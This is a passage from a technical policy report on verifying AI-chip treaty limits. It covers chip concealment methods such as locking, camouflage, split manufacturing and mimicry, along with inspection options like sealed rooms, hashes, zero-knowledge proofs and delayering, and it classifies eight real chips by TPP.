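Inspectors could require the key, fix the key inputs at the correct values, use software to remove the gates this makes redundant, and analyse the circuit as usual. They would also have to check whether a different key would turn on more multipliers. Companies would object because anyone who obtains the key may be able to recover the whole design. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) calls this risk a critical concern.

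Some locks would not hinder inspectors. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lock that makes an accelerator serve as a licence to run a particular AI model. The lock shuffles some of the results as they leave the systolic array, and only a chip with the right key puts them in the order the model expects. The array itself is not locked, so inspectors could count its MAC units without the key.

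### Camouflaged cells

Camouflaged cells are gates that look alike but behave differently. Some contain transistors that are permanently on or off because of their doping, the impurities that set how silicon conducts. According to *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging* (2026), these gates look the same as standard ones under an electron microscope.

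Designers use camouflage against people who take finished chips apart. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Obfuscating the Interconnects* that most such schemes depend on a foundry the designer trusts. Camouflage should work less well against an inspector with the design file, because the foundry has to know which transistors to treat differently. Those instructions must be in the layout's doping layers or reach the foundry some other way. An inspector with every layer could compare each cell with the foundry's library and list those that differ. If the foundry received separate instructions, the registered file would not describe the real chip.

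The table gives the measured overhead of locking and camouflage. Delay is the time a signal takes to travel the slowest path, so a longer delay means a slower clock.

| Method | Area | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four established locks | −1% to +12% | −1% to +18% | −10% to +6% |
| Lock with an encryption circuit | +2% to +106% | 2 to 11 times | +51% to +73% |
| One camouflaged gate instead of a NAND gate | 4 times | 5.5 times | 1.6 times |
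| Up to 40% of one circuit's gates camouflaged | Not given | About +30% | About +70% |
| Camouflaged wiring throughout a circuit | +33% | +25% | +19% |

The two rows on locks come from Aksoy and colleagues' synthesis results. Some locked circuits came out slightly smaller or faster than the originals, probably because synthesis software finds a somewhat different arrangement each time. The encryption circuit has a fixed size, so it added 106% to the smallest test circuit and only 2% to the largest. Its inputs stay constant while the chip runs, so it probably uses much less power and slows the chip much less than the table suggests.

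The fourth row comes from *Threshold-Dependent Camouflaged Cells to Secure Circuits Against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2016), and the third and fifth come from Patnaik and colleagues. Their method uses dummy wires and contacts instead of unusual transistors, and it can camouflage a whole circuit. They calculate that four earlier schemes could camouflage only about 33% to 68% of the gates in typical test circuits, because each imitates only a few types of gate.

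### Fabrication split between plants

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and lowest wires, and a second plant adds the upper wires, so the first foundry never sees the complete circuit. If the registry held only that foundry's file, the inspector would have an incomplete netlist.

*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that working demonstrations of the technique lost about 5% in performance. It also describes attacks that guess the missing wires, mostly by assuming that software places connected gates close together. The first attack restored an average of 96% of the connections on circuits of up to about 3,500 gates. On a circuit of 847,000 gates split just above the second layer of wiring, the best attack restored about 5%, so inspectors could not expect to rebuild an accelerator's netlist this way.

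The file sent to the first foundry would still contain all the transistors, so the die area and the repeated blocks would be visible. On-chip memories typically use four or five layers of wiring, so a designer who split the chip lower than that would have to redesign them. Splitting a chip between two foundries is also conspicuous. It isn't part of the normal supply chain, the two plants need compatible processes, and the first foundry would notice that the file lacks the wiring a working chip needs. A registry could refuse any file without all the layers and require the second plant to report the wafers it finishes. Perez and Pagliarini note that the full netlist entirely removes the protection that splitting provides, so netlist access would also solve the problem.

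### Reconfigurable logic

The design file for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) doesn't show what the chip will compute, because users configure the chip after purchase. The file shows small lookup tables, which can act as almost any gate, and switchable wires between them. Most FPGAs lose their configuration without power and load it again from a separate file at every start.

Filing an FPGA's configuration in the registry would help little, because the owner can replace it at any time. The configuration file would also be hard to read. Its format is usually secret, and Karadağ and colleagues found no peer-reviewed public tool that can recover an arbitrary netlist from such a file.

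This flexibility is hard to use to hide an accelerator from inspectors because it makes the circuit much larger and slower. Engineers commonly estimate that a circuit built from lookup tables takes 20 to 40 times the area of fixed gates and runs at a third to a quarter of the speed. Reaching a TPP of 1,600 at 1.5 GHz takes 33,000 16-bit MAC units. At the earlier 7 nm estimate of 307 square micrometres per unit, they occupy about 10 square millimetres as fixed gates. With lookup tables that take 30 times the area and run at a third of the speed, the same performance would need about 900 square millimetres, more than the largest die that lithography machines can normally print. A newer node or a simpler number format would make the design fit, but it would still be a poor accelerator.

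FPGAs meant for heavy arithmetic contain fixed multipliers as well as reconfigurable logic. Inspectors could count the multipliers in the file and assume that the owner will use all of them at full speed. A designer could also put a small reconfigurable region inside an ordinary chip to control fixed multipliers. The multipliers would still be in the netlist, but inspectors could not tell how often the chip would use them, so they would have to assume the maximum.

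### Arithmetic spread among other circuits

A designer could avoid a visible array by scattering MAC units among control logic and memory. A layout search would then find neither a regular grid nor compact blocks like the tensor cores it could find in a GPU.

No one seems to have measured how much scattering the units would slow a chip or raise its power use. The effect could be large, because scattered units would need longer wires than units in an array, and longer wires use more power and limit the clock speed. A designer who wanted to save effort would also probably scatter the units once, within a tile, and repeat the tile across the chip, where software could find it.

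With the netlist, inspectors could still count the adders, since scattering them doesn't reduce their number. With only the layout and the cell library, inspectors could compare the share of adder cells in each region with that in similar products, but this would be much less conclusive.

### Whether a useful accelerator is too large to hide

Concealment on a useful scale is arguably self-defeating. A powerful accelerator needs a large area of advanced silicon, a lot of power, fast memory or links, and tens of thousands of similar units. None of these concealment methods reduces a chip's size or its need for power and data, and most increase them. The server version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts at roughly 1 volt, a current of around 700 amperes. The die needs thousands of power contacts to carry that current, and no phone processor has anything similar.

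This is a good argument against disguising an accelerator as a small chip. The measured overheads don't support the further argument that concealment would make the accelerator too slow to be worth building. If camouflaging all the wiring of the H200 added 33% to its area and 19% to its delay, performance per square millimetre would fall to about 63% of the original. A die of the same size would still have a TPP of about 10,000, twice the limit of 4,800. Patnaik and colleagues measured these overheads on much smaller circuits with a 45 nm cell library, so a real accelerator might lose more performance, but the loss would have to be far greater to bring it below the limit.

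The designer could also conceal only the multipliers. By the earlier estimate, MAC units occupy about 5% of the A100's die. If each gate in them took four times the area, they would need about another 15% of the die's current area. If they also used 5.5 times the power, that would be a more serious problem, because busy tensor cores probably account for much of the chip's power use.

### Passing as another large chip

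The best objection to the argument from size is that a designer only has to create enough doubt about what kind of chip it is, without hiding that it is large. A chip for a large network switch also has a big die, uses hundreds of watts, and contains repeated blocks, large memories and very fast links. Some router chips even use HBM. If the treaty required inspectors to prove that a block multiplies, a designer could get an accelerator registered as a switch by preventing that proof.

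*Scalable IP Mimicry* (Fan, Rushevich and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence. It uses camouflaged gates to make one circuit look like another of similar size. The largest test disguised a 45,740-gate multiplier as a decoy circuit that calculates logarithms, which increased the area by 14% or 28% depending on the method. A neural network trained to recognise circuits identified the decoy more often than the multiplier. Attempts to recover the true function with a SAT solver ran out of time or memory. *Designing with Deception* (2025), which describes an earlier form of the technique, reports the same solver failures for many disguised circuits, whereas the solver typically unlocked logic-locked circuits of similar area within milliseconds.

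These results are less alarming for a registry than they sound. A logarithm circuit is itself arithmetic, so the largest test doesn't show that a multiplier can pass as packet-handling logic. Fan and colleagues came closer in a smaller test, where they disguised a 16-bit multiplier as a circuit that shifts bits. One method kept the multiplier exact but doubled its area. The other added only 5% to the area, but the resulting multiplier was about 97% correct. Both methods depend on camouflaged gates, which inspectors could detect if they had the doping layers.

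Repetition would help the designer as well as the inspector, however, because the designer could disguise one tensor core and copy it across the die. By the earlier estimate, the multipliers in one of the H100's tensor cores have about 340,000 gates, only seven or eight times as many as the largest circuit in the test. Published research is therefore closer to disguising an accelerator than it would seem from the size of the whole chip.

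Inspectors could respond by testing the cover story. If a company declares a switch with 512 links of 100 Gb/s each, inspectors could look up how much area other companies use for the logic and memory in such a switch at the same node. If others use 500 square millimetres and this one uses 800, the company should be able to explain the difference. But it might truthfully answer that its product has extra features, and inspectors would still have to decide whether to believe it.

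### Counting unexplained blocks as arithmetic

A treaty could deal with such doubts by counting every unexplained block as full of MAC units. The designer would then have to prove that a block does something else, whereas inspectors would otherwise have to prove that it multiplies. Making the file harder to read would no longer help the designer, because it would only raise the chip's official TPP. The US presumption about advanced chips works in a similar way, but it applies to a whole chip, not just its unexplained blocks.

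The rule would be very strict if inspectors used the most cautious assumptions. At 7 nm, with 307 square micrometres per 16-bit unit and a 3 GHz clock, each square millimetre of unexplained logic would count as a TPP of about 313, so about 15 square millimetres would reach 4,800. That is less than 2% of an 800-square-millimetre die, and many ordinary chips contain more than that in licensed blocks that their designers can't see inside.

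Inspectors could instead rate unexplained area at the performance density of the best known accelerator. At the H200's density of about 19, a block would have to cover roughly 250 square millimetres to reach 4,800. But that density is an average over the whole die, including its memory and interfaces. A designer could declare those parts honestly and leave only the arithmetic circuits unexplained, in a much smaller block. The parties would have to negotiate a workable figure between this average and the density of the arithmetic circuits alone.

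The rule would cost companies that openly build accelerators little, since their chips count as accelerators anyway. It would mainly harm honest makers of other large chips. A switch company that locks its design against copying would have to hand over the key. A company that licenses blocks would depend on its suppliers to explain them, although each supplier could do this once for all its customers. Small firms would find the work hardest because they have few engineers to spare. FPGA makers would need a separate rule, since most of their logic has no fixed function to explain. Governments would resist opening chips used for encryption or weapons.

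The harm from a mistake would depend on the rest of the treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a switch that inspectors wrongly counted as an AI chip could still be sold, but each sale would need authorisation and tracking. If a treaty capped each country's total computing capacity, the same mistake would use up part of the country's allowance.

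## Examining secret designs and checking that the chip matches the file

An inspector with a chip's netlist could settle most disputes about what the chip is, but the netlist is also what a rival company or foreign intelligence service would most like to have. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of the company's 2 nm process. Cankaya reports in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that investigators found the suspects had photographed over 1,000 confidential images from TSMC screens. A registry with every company's layouts would be an even more attractive target.

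### Registries that already hold chip layouts

Some governments already collect chip layouts. US law protects "mask works", the sets of images that define a chip's layers, but owners must apply for registration within two years of first selling the chip to keep this protection. The statute, reproduced in Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Chapter 9*, protects owners against copying for ten years. It doesn't protect any idea, process or method of operation, and it lets other people reproduce a layout to analyse it.

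The U.S. Copyright Office's *§ 211.5 Deposit of identifying material*, which dates from 1985, requires applicants to send four chips and a picture of every layer if the chip is already on sale. The pictures must be magnified at least 20 times and stored in a letter-size format. The transistor gates on a 5 nm chip are about 51 nanometres apart, so they would be a thousandth of a millimetre apart in a picture magnified 20 times. Spacing them a tenth of a millimetre apart would take a magnification of about 2,000, which would make a picture of the H100's die about 57 metres across.

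Applicants can also withhold trade secrets. If the chip is on sale, they may withhold up to two of every five layers and send a printout of the design data or a partly blacked-out picture instead. If the chip isn't on sale yet, they can generally withhold any layer. A treaty registry would receive designs before the chips go on sale, so if it copied this exemption, companies could withhold the transistor layer, where inspectors would look for arrays.

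China has registered chip layouts since the State Council's *Regulations on the Protection of Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits* (2001) took effect. Applicants file a copy or drawing of the layout, and sample chips if the product is on sale. Under the 2001 implementing rules, they could keep up to half the area of an unsold design confidential, in a sealed folder that officials could open only for an infringement case.

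In July 2026, China's premier signed a revised regulation on chip layout designs, which was scheduled to take effect on 15 October. According to eSecurity Planet's *China Tightens Chip Design Rules, Raises Bar for IP Protection* (2026), the regulation requires applicants to declare that their design is original and identify its novel parts, and it lets others challenge a registration. It also covers photonic circuits, which work with light, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's 2026 IC Layout-Design Reform and Lessons for Brazil's IP Agenda* (2026). A treaty registry should cover these circuits too, since some companies are developing photonic AI accelerators.

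Both systems exist to settle who owns a layout. Registration is voluntary and can come long after the first sale, and applicants don't have to file a netlist or clock speed. Officials therefore have no reason to work out how fast a chip is, and little evidence to help them do so. A treaty could still borrow two of their practices. Sealed deposits would protect secrets until a dispute arose, and inspectors could compare sample chips with those produced later.

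### A sealed room that returns only a class

Inspectors might not need to see a design if they could agree with the company on a program to classify it. The company would bring its file to an offline computer in a guarded room. The program would measure the die, search for arrays, estimate the number of MAC units, and display one of three results: below the limit, above it, or unclear. The company would then watch someone destroy the computer's storage.

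A choice among three results can carry at most about 1.6 bits, while a layout file contains trillions. If a company knew exactly how the program worked, it could adjust an accelerator's design until the program cleared it. Inspectors could prevent this by keeping part of the program secret. The company could accept that secrecy because even a program written to spy could reveal at most about 1.6 bits per run. For this limit to hold, the room would have to hide other signals, such as how long the program ran.

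In the sealed room, the program runs at normal speed, unlike with the cryptographic methods described below, so it could process a whole accelerator. Harack and colleagues propose a similar but larger facility, a data centre that several states have verified and that can run computations on secret data. They intend it for AI workloads, but it could presumably analyse chip designs too.

The chip industry already uses a weaker form of this idea. The IEEE 1735 standard lets a company encrypt a design so that a customer's software can process it without showing it to the customer. *BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have found weaknesses in how commercial tools apply the standard. A treaty body would therefore have to control the computer as well as the software.

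### What happened with nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem, because a warhead's radiation can show that it contains plutonium, but a detailed measurement also reveals secrets of its design. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative, which developed a device called an information barrier. A detector measured a closed container. A computer in a shielded enclosure then checked whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount, and showed inspectors the results only as red or green lights.

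Prototypes worked in demonstrations, but the initiative ended in 2002 without any state using the method for real inspections. Such devices are hard to adopt partly because the state that owns the warhead wants to control all equipment that comes near it, in case the equipment leaks secrets. The inspectors then can't be sure that the state hasn't altered the device to show a green light. Britain and Norway began building a barrier together in 2007 so that both would understand every part, but inspectors still couldn't fully trust a device after the host had been alone with it.

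The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser later built a prototype for inspecting warheads around the 6502, a processor from 1975, because nobody is likely to have hidden a trap for inspectors in such an old, simple chip. Chip inspectors couldn't use such an old processor, because searching billions of shapes takes modern computers, whose own chips nobody has fully checked. Instead, each side could supply a computer, and the inspectors could run the program on both and compare the results. Each side could also bring several identical machines and let the other choose one to use and another to take apart.

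Information barriers also confirmed less than inspectors wanted to know. A container confirmed to hold enough weapons-grade plutonium might contain a warhead or just a lump of metal. Similarly, a program that looked only for regular arrays would miss an accelerator whose designer had scattered its MAC units.

The nuclear treaties that worked mostly didn't require inspectors to look inside warheads. Baker found that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear treaties had no known major failures, and that inspections under the US-Russian treaties mostly involved simple measurements. States even agreed to disclose information that sounds very sensitive, such as the locations of nuclear weapon bases. This is an argument for basing chip limits, where possible, on facts that reveal little about a design, such as die area, process node and the number of HBM stacks. Inspectors would then need the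 sealed room only for chips they couldn't classify from these facts.

### Hashes and neutral examiners

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 256 bits long. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, and changing a single shape in the layout changes the hash completely. A company could keep its layout and submit only the hash at tape-out. If inspectors later challenged the design, the company would have to produce a file with the same hash, so it couldn't replace the original without being detected. The foundry could also submit a hash of the file it received, and the two hashes would have to match.

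A company wouldn't have to reveal its whole layout. It could divide the die into squares of one square millimetre and file a hash of each square's layout data. The H100's die would have about 800 squares. If the company had filed false data for 5% of them, and inspectors picked 60 squares at random for it to reveal and compared those with the chip, they would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one false square while seeing only 7.5% of the design.

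A hash would show that a design existed, but the registry could not tell whether it was an accelerator until the company opened the file. The rules would also have to treat refusing to open a file, or claiming to have lost it, as a violation, because otherwise a company with something to hide would refuse.

A neutral examiner could read the design right away and report only the result. Experienced engineers would handle an unfamiliar chip better than a fixed program would, and they could ask its designers questions. But they can't forget what they have seen, and many of the best-qualified people have worked for a chip company or will want to later. It would also be hard to agree on who is neutral. The January 2026 US rule for exports to China relies on independent laboratories, but they must be in the United States, and China would be unlikely to accept that for its own designs.

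Foundries already hold the layouts of competing companies, and their business depends on keeping those layouts secret. In principle, a foundry could run the agreed program and pass on the result, if the treaty overrode contracts that forbid such analysis. But TSMC depends heavily on the goodwill of the Taiwanese and American governments, and SMIC on China's, so each side would probably want someone to check the other's foundry.

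### Zero-knowledge proofs about circuits

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing almost nothing else. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) presents a system for proving that a secret circuit computes the same function as a public one. The system could show, for example, that a hidden block is a multiplier without revealing its internal design.

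As in an ordinary equivalence check, the company starts from a logical formula that can be true only if the two circuits' outputs can differ. It then finds a proof, made of many small steps, that the formula contradicts itself. The company commits to every step, which is like locking each one in an envelope, and the inspector uses cryptography to check the steps without opening the envelopes.

A dishonest company could hide a contradiction in its part of the formula, which would let it "prove" anything. The system therefore makes the company show that its part has a solution on its own. The company must also show that its hidden wires meet the public circuit only at the inputs and outputs. The inspector still learns the approximate number of gates and the length of the proof.

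The method works so far only for very small circuits:

| Secret circuit | Proving time | With a faster version that leaks slightly more |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit multiplier | 53 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5-bit multiplier | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 6-bit multiplier | 69 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 8-bit floating-point multiplier | 27 seconds | 11 seconds |

The floating-point multiplier is quick to prove because it multiplies only the few significant digits of each number. For ordinary multipliers, each extra bit made the proof eight to ten times slower. At that rate, the proof would take three to five days for an 8-bit multiplier, the size needed for bfloat16, and 4 to 13 years for an 11-bit one, the size needed for standard 16-bit floating-point numbers. Shen and colleagues report that larger circuits ran out of memory or time, so even the 8-bit proof might fail.

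There may be an easier way to check small multipliers. Earlier systems let a company prove in zero knowledge what its circuit outputs for inputs the inspector chooses. An 8-bit multiplier is small enough for the inspector to test every input this way, although no one seems to have measured how long that would take. For large circuits, Shen and colleagues correctly object that such tests can miss rare cases.

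More fundamentally, such proofs show only that a chip has at least a certain number of multipliers, which isn't enough to clear it because it could have more. The proofs could help more if the treaty counted unexplained blocks as arithmetic. A company could then publish what a block does and prove that its secret circuit does exactly that, without revealing the circuit's design. This would suit blocks with standard functions, such as encryption, better than blocks whose function is secret.

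Liu and colleagues take a different approach, which lets one party with a secret design and another with a secret question about it compute the answer together without showing each other their data. Their largest successful test was a memory controller with 1,786 lines of hardware description code. Checking one property took 294 seconds after they removed the logic that couldn't affect the answer. Without this pruning it took about 37 days, compared with 38 seconds for ordinary software with no secrecy.

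Pruning would probably help much less with an accelerator. Liu and colleagues note that it removes little from circuits dominated by arithmetic, where each result depends on a large share of the logic. The company also does the pruning, and the system is designed for parties that follow the rules, which can't be taken for granted under a treaty. For now, the sealed room seems to be the only one of these private methods that could classify a complete accelerator.

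### Taking chips apart to compare them with the layout

All the methods so far examine only a design file. A company could register the design of a network switch and have the foundry make an accelerator instead, so inspectors would need to take some finished chips and compare them with the registered design.

Inspectors should choose the samples themselves, from different wafers and production runs. Masks print the same pattern all over a wafer, so a foundry would normally substitute whole wafers at a time. If a tenth of the dies had a different design, 29 random samples would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one in a hundred did, inspectors would need 299 samples for the same chance. Each of these chips may be worth tens of thousands of dollars, and detailed examination destroys it.

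Karadağ and colleagues describe how laboratories photograph a chip's layers. Technicians remove a plastic package with acid, or mill away a metal lid. They often cut one die in half to see how thick its layers are. Then they strip another die layer by layer with liquid chemicals, polishing or ion beams. They have to keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the next layer. An electron microscope photographs each layer as a grid of small overlapping pictures, which software joins before lining up the layers.

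Software must then identify every transistor and wire to recover an unknown netlist. A speck of dust can hide a connection, and a single wrong wire can change what the circuit appears to do. A perfect result requires several samples of the same chip, because mistakes in removing layers can't be undone.

Published research is also far behind the chips that a treaty would cover. In the review by Karadağ and colleagues, most studies that report a process node used chips between 180 nm and 28 nm. Only four examined chips with fin-shaped transistors, which the industry introduced around 2012, and none examined the stacked-sheet transistors that followed around 2022. Commercial and government laboratories can do more than they publish, as TechInsights' work on 7 nm Huawei chips shows.

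Detailed imaging is slow even for small, old chips. In University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021), one pass over a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 millimetres takes minutes at the coarsest settings and almost 31 days at the finest. At the finest settings, one microscope would need about 31 years for a die as large as the H100's. Newer microscopes that use many beams at once are much faster, but inspectors could probably still image only part of each die in detail.

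### Why a known layout makes the job easier

When an inspector has the registered layout, software only has to check whether photographs of the chip show the expected cell at each position. The inspector doesn't have to work out what the circuit does. Photographs of the transistor layer can be enough, so the laboratory can thin the die from the back and leave the many layers of wiring intact. Errors also matter less, because an engineer can re-examine any cell that the software flags.

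Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested whether chips could be checked against their layout files, using four real chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. One team changed a few cells in the layouts so that they no longer matched the chips, and another searched for the differences. The second team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three on the 28 nm chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Electronics For You reports that the software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000.

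Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same pictures. They averaged many examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, small vertical connections that show up as bright spots. Their method found every change on all four chips. It raised fewer false alarms than the original analysis on three chips but more on the 65 nm chip, where it misclassified bright flaws in the pictures as vias.

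Some cells with different functions still looked the same, mostly pairs in which one outputs the opposite of the other. This matters a great deal when looking for a hidden backdoor, which may take only a few gates. It matters much less for classification, because turning a switch into an accelerator would mean changing millions of gates, and inspectors would have many chances to notice.

For the same reason, inspectors could probably work with much coarser pictures than these studies used. A photograph showing only the outlines of blocks would be enough to check whether a die had the registered size and arrangement. Infrared light passes through silicon, so inspectors might be able to take this picture from the back without destroying the die. Dorschel and colleagues note that infrared imaging has limited resolution, and that sharper X-ray methods have so far needed a particle accelerator.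 Inspectors could check every sample with a coarse picture, then take one or two apart and compare randomly chosen small areas in detail.

No one appears to have published a test of this procedure on a modern accelerator. It would reveal that one chip had been substituted for another, but a designer who expected coarse pictures could try to fit different circuits into blocks with the same outlines. Inspectors would then need the detailed comparison to find the difference, and published methods remain largely untested at the process nodes used for modern accelerators.

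### A permanent record of chip identifiers

Taking apart a sample shows what that chip is, but inspectors also need to know how many others the foundry made. Modern chips commonly carry an electronic identifier, which the foundry burns into fuses while testing the wafer. The identifier typically gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package.

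Cankaya proposes that TSMC commit to its record of these identifiers now, before anyone has a strong motive to change it. TSMC would build a Merkle tree by hashing every entry, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remained, and would publish only that last hash, called the root. Altering or deleting any entry later would change the root. To prove that one chip was among a million, TSMC would need to reveal only that chip's entry and about 20 hashes.

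The proposal is cheap and reveals almost nothing. Cankaya infers that TSMC has a complete record because it would need one to track its production, but TSMC hasn't confirmed this. The root protects only what TSMC entered. Cankaya considers false entries unlikely for chips made before governments had a reason to hide them. That argument would be weaker once a treaty was in force, because a state could order its foundry to leave some wafers out of the record.

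A treaty could require the foundry to record the hash of the layout it used for each production lot. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar chip in a data centre could then read its identifier, look up the lot, and find the registered design. They would need this record because the identifier alone does not show what a chip can do. Neighbouring dies on a wafer have almost the same identifier whether they are accelerators or phone processors. Inspectors would still need to take apart a chip from the lot to confirm that the foundry had recorded the right layout.

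If the dies in Huawei's processors had carried readable identifiers, inspectors with access to TSMC's record could have traced the dies to Sophgo's order without comparing the circuits under a microscope.

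## A worked classification of eight kinds of chip

Inspectors would need a rule for turning this evidence into a verdict. A good way to test one is to apply it to chips whose makers have published their performance. Here, an accelerator is any product that reaches the upper-tier thresholds of entry 3A090 (a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 or more), whatever market it is for.

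### Specifications

Most of the figures below come from the chips' makers. The die areas of the Intel and Apple chips are outside estimates.

| Kind of chip | Example | Node | Die area (mm²) | Transistors (billions) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Peak dense rate | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPU | Nvidia H200 | 5 nm | 814 | 80 | HBM3E | 4,800 | 989.5 TFLOPS at 16 bits | 15,832 |
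| Games GPU | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 5 nm | 750 | 92.2 | GDDR7 | 1,792 | 838 TFLOPS at 8 bits | 6,704 |
| Server processor | Intel Xeon 6980P | Intel 3, Intel 7 | About 2,300 | Missing | DDR5 | 614 | 524 TOPS at 8 bits | 4,194 |
| Laptop processor | Apple M1 Max | 5 nm | About 432 | 57 | LPDDR5 | 400 | 11 TOPS | 176 |
| Network switch | Nvidia Spectrum-4 | 5 nm | Missing | 100 | On the die | Missing | Missing | Missing |
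| FPGA | AMD VU37P | 16 nm | Missing | Missing | HBM2 | 460 | 16 TOPS at 27 bits | 434 |
| Bitcoin miner | Bitmain BM1398 | 7 nm | Missing | Missing | On the die | Missing | No multiplication | 0 |
| Accelerator with on-chip memory | GroqChip | 14 nm | 725 | 26.8 | 230 MB on the die | About 80,000 | 750 TOPS at 8 bits | 6,000 |

The Xeon's rate is based on 128 cores, each able to complete 1,024 8-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, at the base clock of 2 GHz. The M1 Max's TPP is based on the assumption that its neural engine, the part for AI work, uses 16-bit numbers. Each of the FPGA's 9,024 fixed multipliers takes one 27-bit and one 18-bit number, and its TPP is calculated using the longer length, 27 bits.

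### Verdicts at each level of access

At each level, inspectors can clear the chip, classify it as an accelerator, or refer it for closer reading. They can generally believe a company that declares a rate above a limit, since it has little reason to exaggerate. They should be more skeptical of a declared rate below the limit, unless the foundry confirms that the die is small.

| Example | Specifications | Layout | Layout and netlist |
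|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Accelerator | Accelerator | Accelerator |
| RTX 5090 | Accelerator | Accelerator | Accelerator |
| Xeon 6980P | Refer | Refer | Accelerator |
| M1 Max | Refer | Refer | Clear |
| Spectrum-4 | Refer | Refer | Clear |
| VU37P | Refer | Clear | Clear |
| BM1398 | Clear | Refer | Clear |
| GroqChip | Accelerator | Accelerator | Accelerator |

The last two columns are inferred from published descriptions, because the companies keep the design files secret. The first column assumes honest declarations, which matters most for GroqChip. A quick screen for HBM or more than 30 billion transistors would flag six of the eight chips, but not GroqChip. If Groq had understated the chip's rate, inspectors with only the specifications would probably have cleared it.

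### Games cards

A slide from Nvidia (2025) describes the gaming versions of its Blackwell chips as the "same architecture, optimized for neural rendering", so a layout search would probably match them to the data-centre versions. The match would be a false alarm if the treaty exempted gaming cards, but the RTX 5090 is an accelerator under the definition used here.

The RTX 5090's TPP is 42% of the H200's, but this overstates how useful it is for training, because TPP doesn't account for the precision used in addition. Developers usually multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. According to Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090 does this at 209.5 TFLOPS, half its rate when adding in 16 bits. The H200 does it at 989.5 TFLOPS, so the RTX 5090 is 21% as fast for this work.

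Whether the smaller RTX 5080 counts as an AI accelerator depends on the definition. It performs 450 TFLOPS at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of about 3,602. Its die measures roughly 378 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 9.5. It counts as an accelerator here, but US rules exempt it because Nvidia doesn't market it for data centres. Better access to the design files would not settle this disagreement, since both sides would accept the same figures.

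There is a reasonable case for including such cards. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* cites news reports that Chinese workshops are refitting consumer GPUs for AI work or data centres, for example by upgrading their memory. It estimates that a well-funded buyer could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of them over ten years. By TPP, 300,000 RTX 5080s equal about 68,000 H100s, though their slower links would make them much less useful for training a large model. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number acquired to about a third.

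*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) proposes replacing the marketing test with one based on architectural features. Regulators could define a games chip as one whose architecture inherently limits its AI performance. This definition would suit a registry well because the evidence would be in the design file. But Nvidia would have to design its games chips differently, and would presumably resist.

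### Large processors and switches

The M1 Max has nearly twice as many transistors as the 30 billion limit, but its TPP is only about a ninth of the lowest TPP limit, 1,600. Its graphics cores can also perform 10.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Counting those brings its TPP to about 509, still less than a third of that limit.

US rules let Apple clear such a chip with a data sheet, because Apple is an approved designer. Treaty inspectors could hardly accept the same evidence from a state they suspected of cheating. The layout might not be enough either. Inspectors would find 32 copies of a graphics core, but could not be sure from the shapes alone that the core contained no matrix-multiply hardware. Apple added such hardware to every graphics core in its M5 processor in 2025. Inspectors would need the netlist of one core and proof that the others were copies of it.

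They would also find a die-to-die interface along one edge of the M1 Max. Apple uses it to join two M1 Max dies into the M1 Ultra, a desktop processor. Together, the two dies have a TPP of about 1,000 even with the graphics cores included, so the pair is also below every limit.

Phone processors would exceed the stricter limit of about 11 billion transistors that a safe screen would need at 5 nm. Apple's A17 Pro has 19 billion. Its neural engine performs 35 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 280 at 8 bits. Few companies design phone processors this large, and each usually releases only a few a year, so inspectors could probably review every design.

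The Spectrum-4 switch is harder to tell from an accelerator by size, because it has more transistors than the H200 and Nvidia uses the same version of TSMC's process for both. Its layout should contain long rows of serial lanes and no HBM interfaces, which would fit a switch but also an accelerator that keeps its data on the die.

Finding arithmetic circuits in a network switch chip wouldn't show that it is an AI accelerator. Nvidia's slides list "in-network compute" among the features of its Blackwell systems, meaning that the switches add up results from several GPUs as the data passes through. This takes many adders but few multipliers. Inspectors could clear a switch after confirming that mix in the netlist and showing that any unexplained logic was too small to matter.

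### The server processor

The Xeon 6980P is the hardest of the eight to classify because the result depends on which clock speed is used. Its TPP is 4,194 at its base speed of 2 GHz and would reach the 4,800 threshold at about 2.3 GHz. Intel lists a top speed of 3.2 GHz with all cores busy, which would give a TPP of 6,711. The chip would probably run slower than that during heavy matrix work, but timing analysis would almost certainly show that its circuits can run faster than 2.3 GHz, so inspectors with the netlist would have to classify it as an accelerator.

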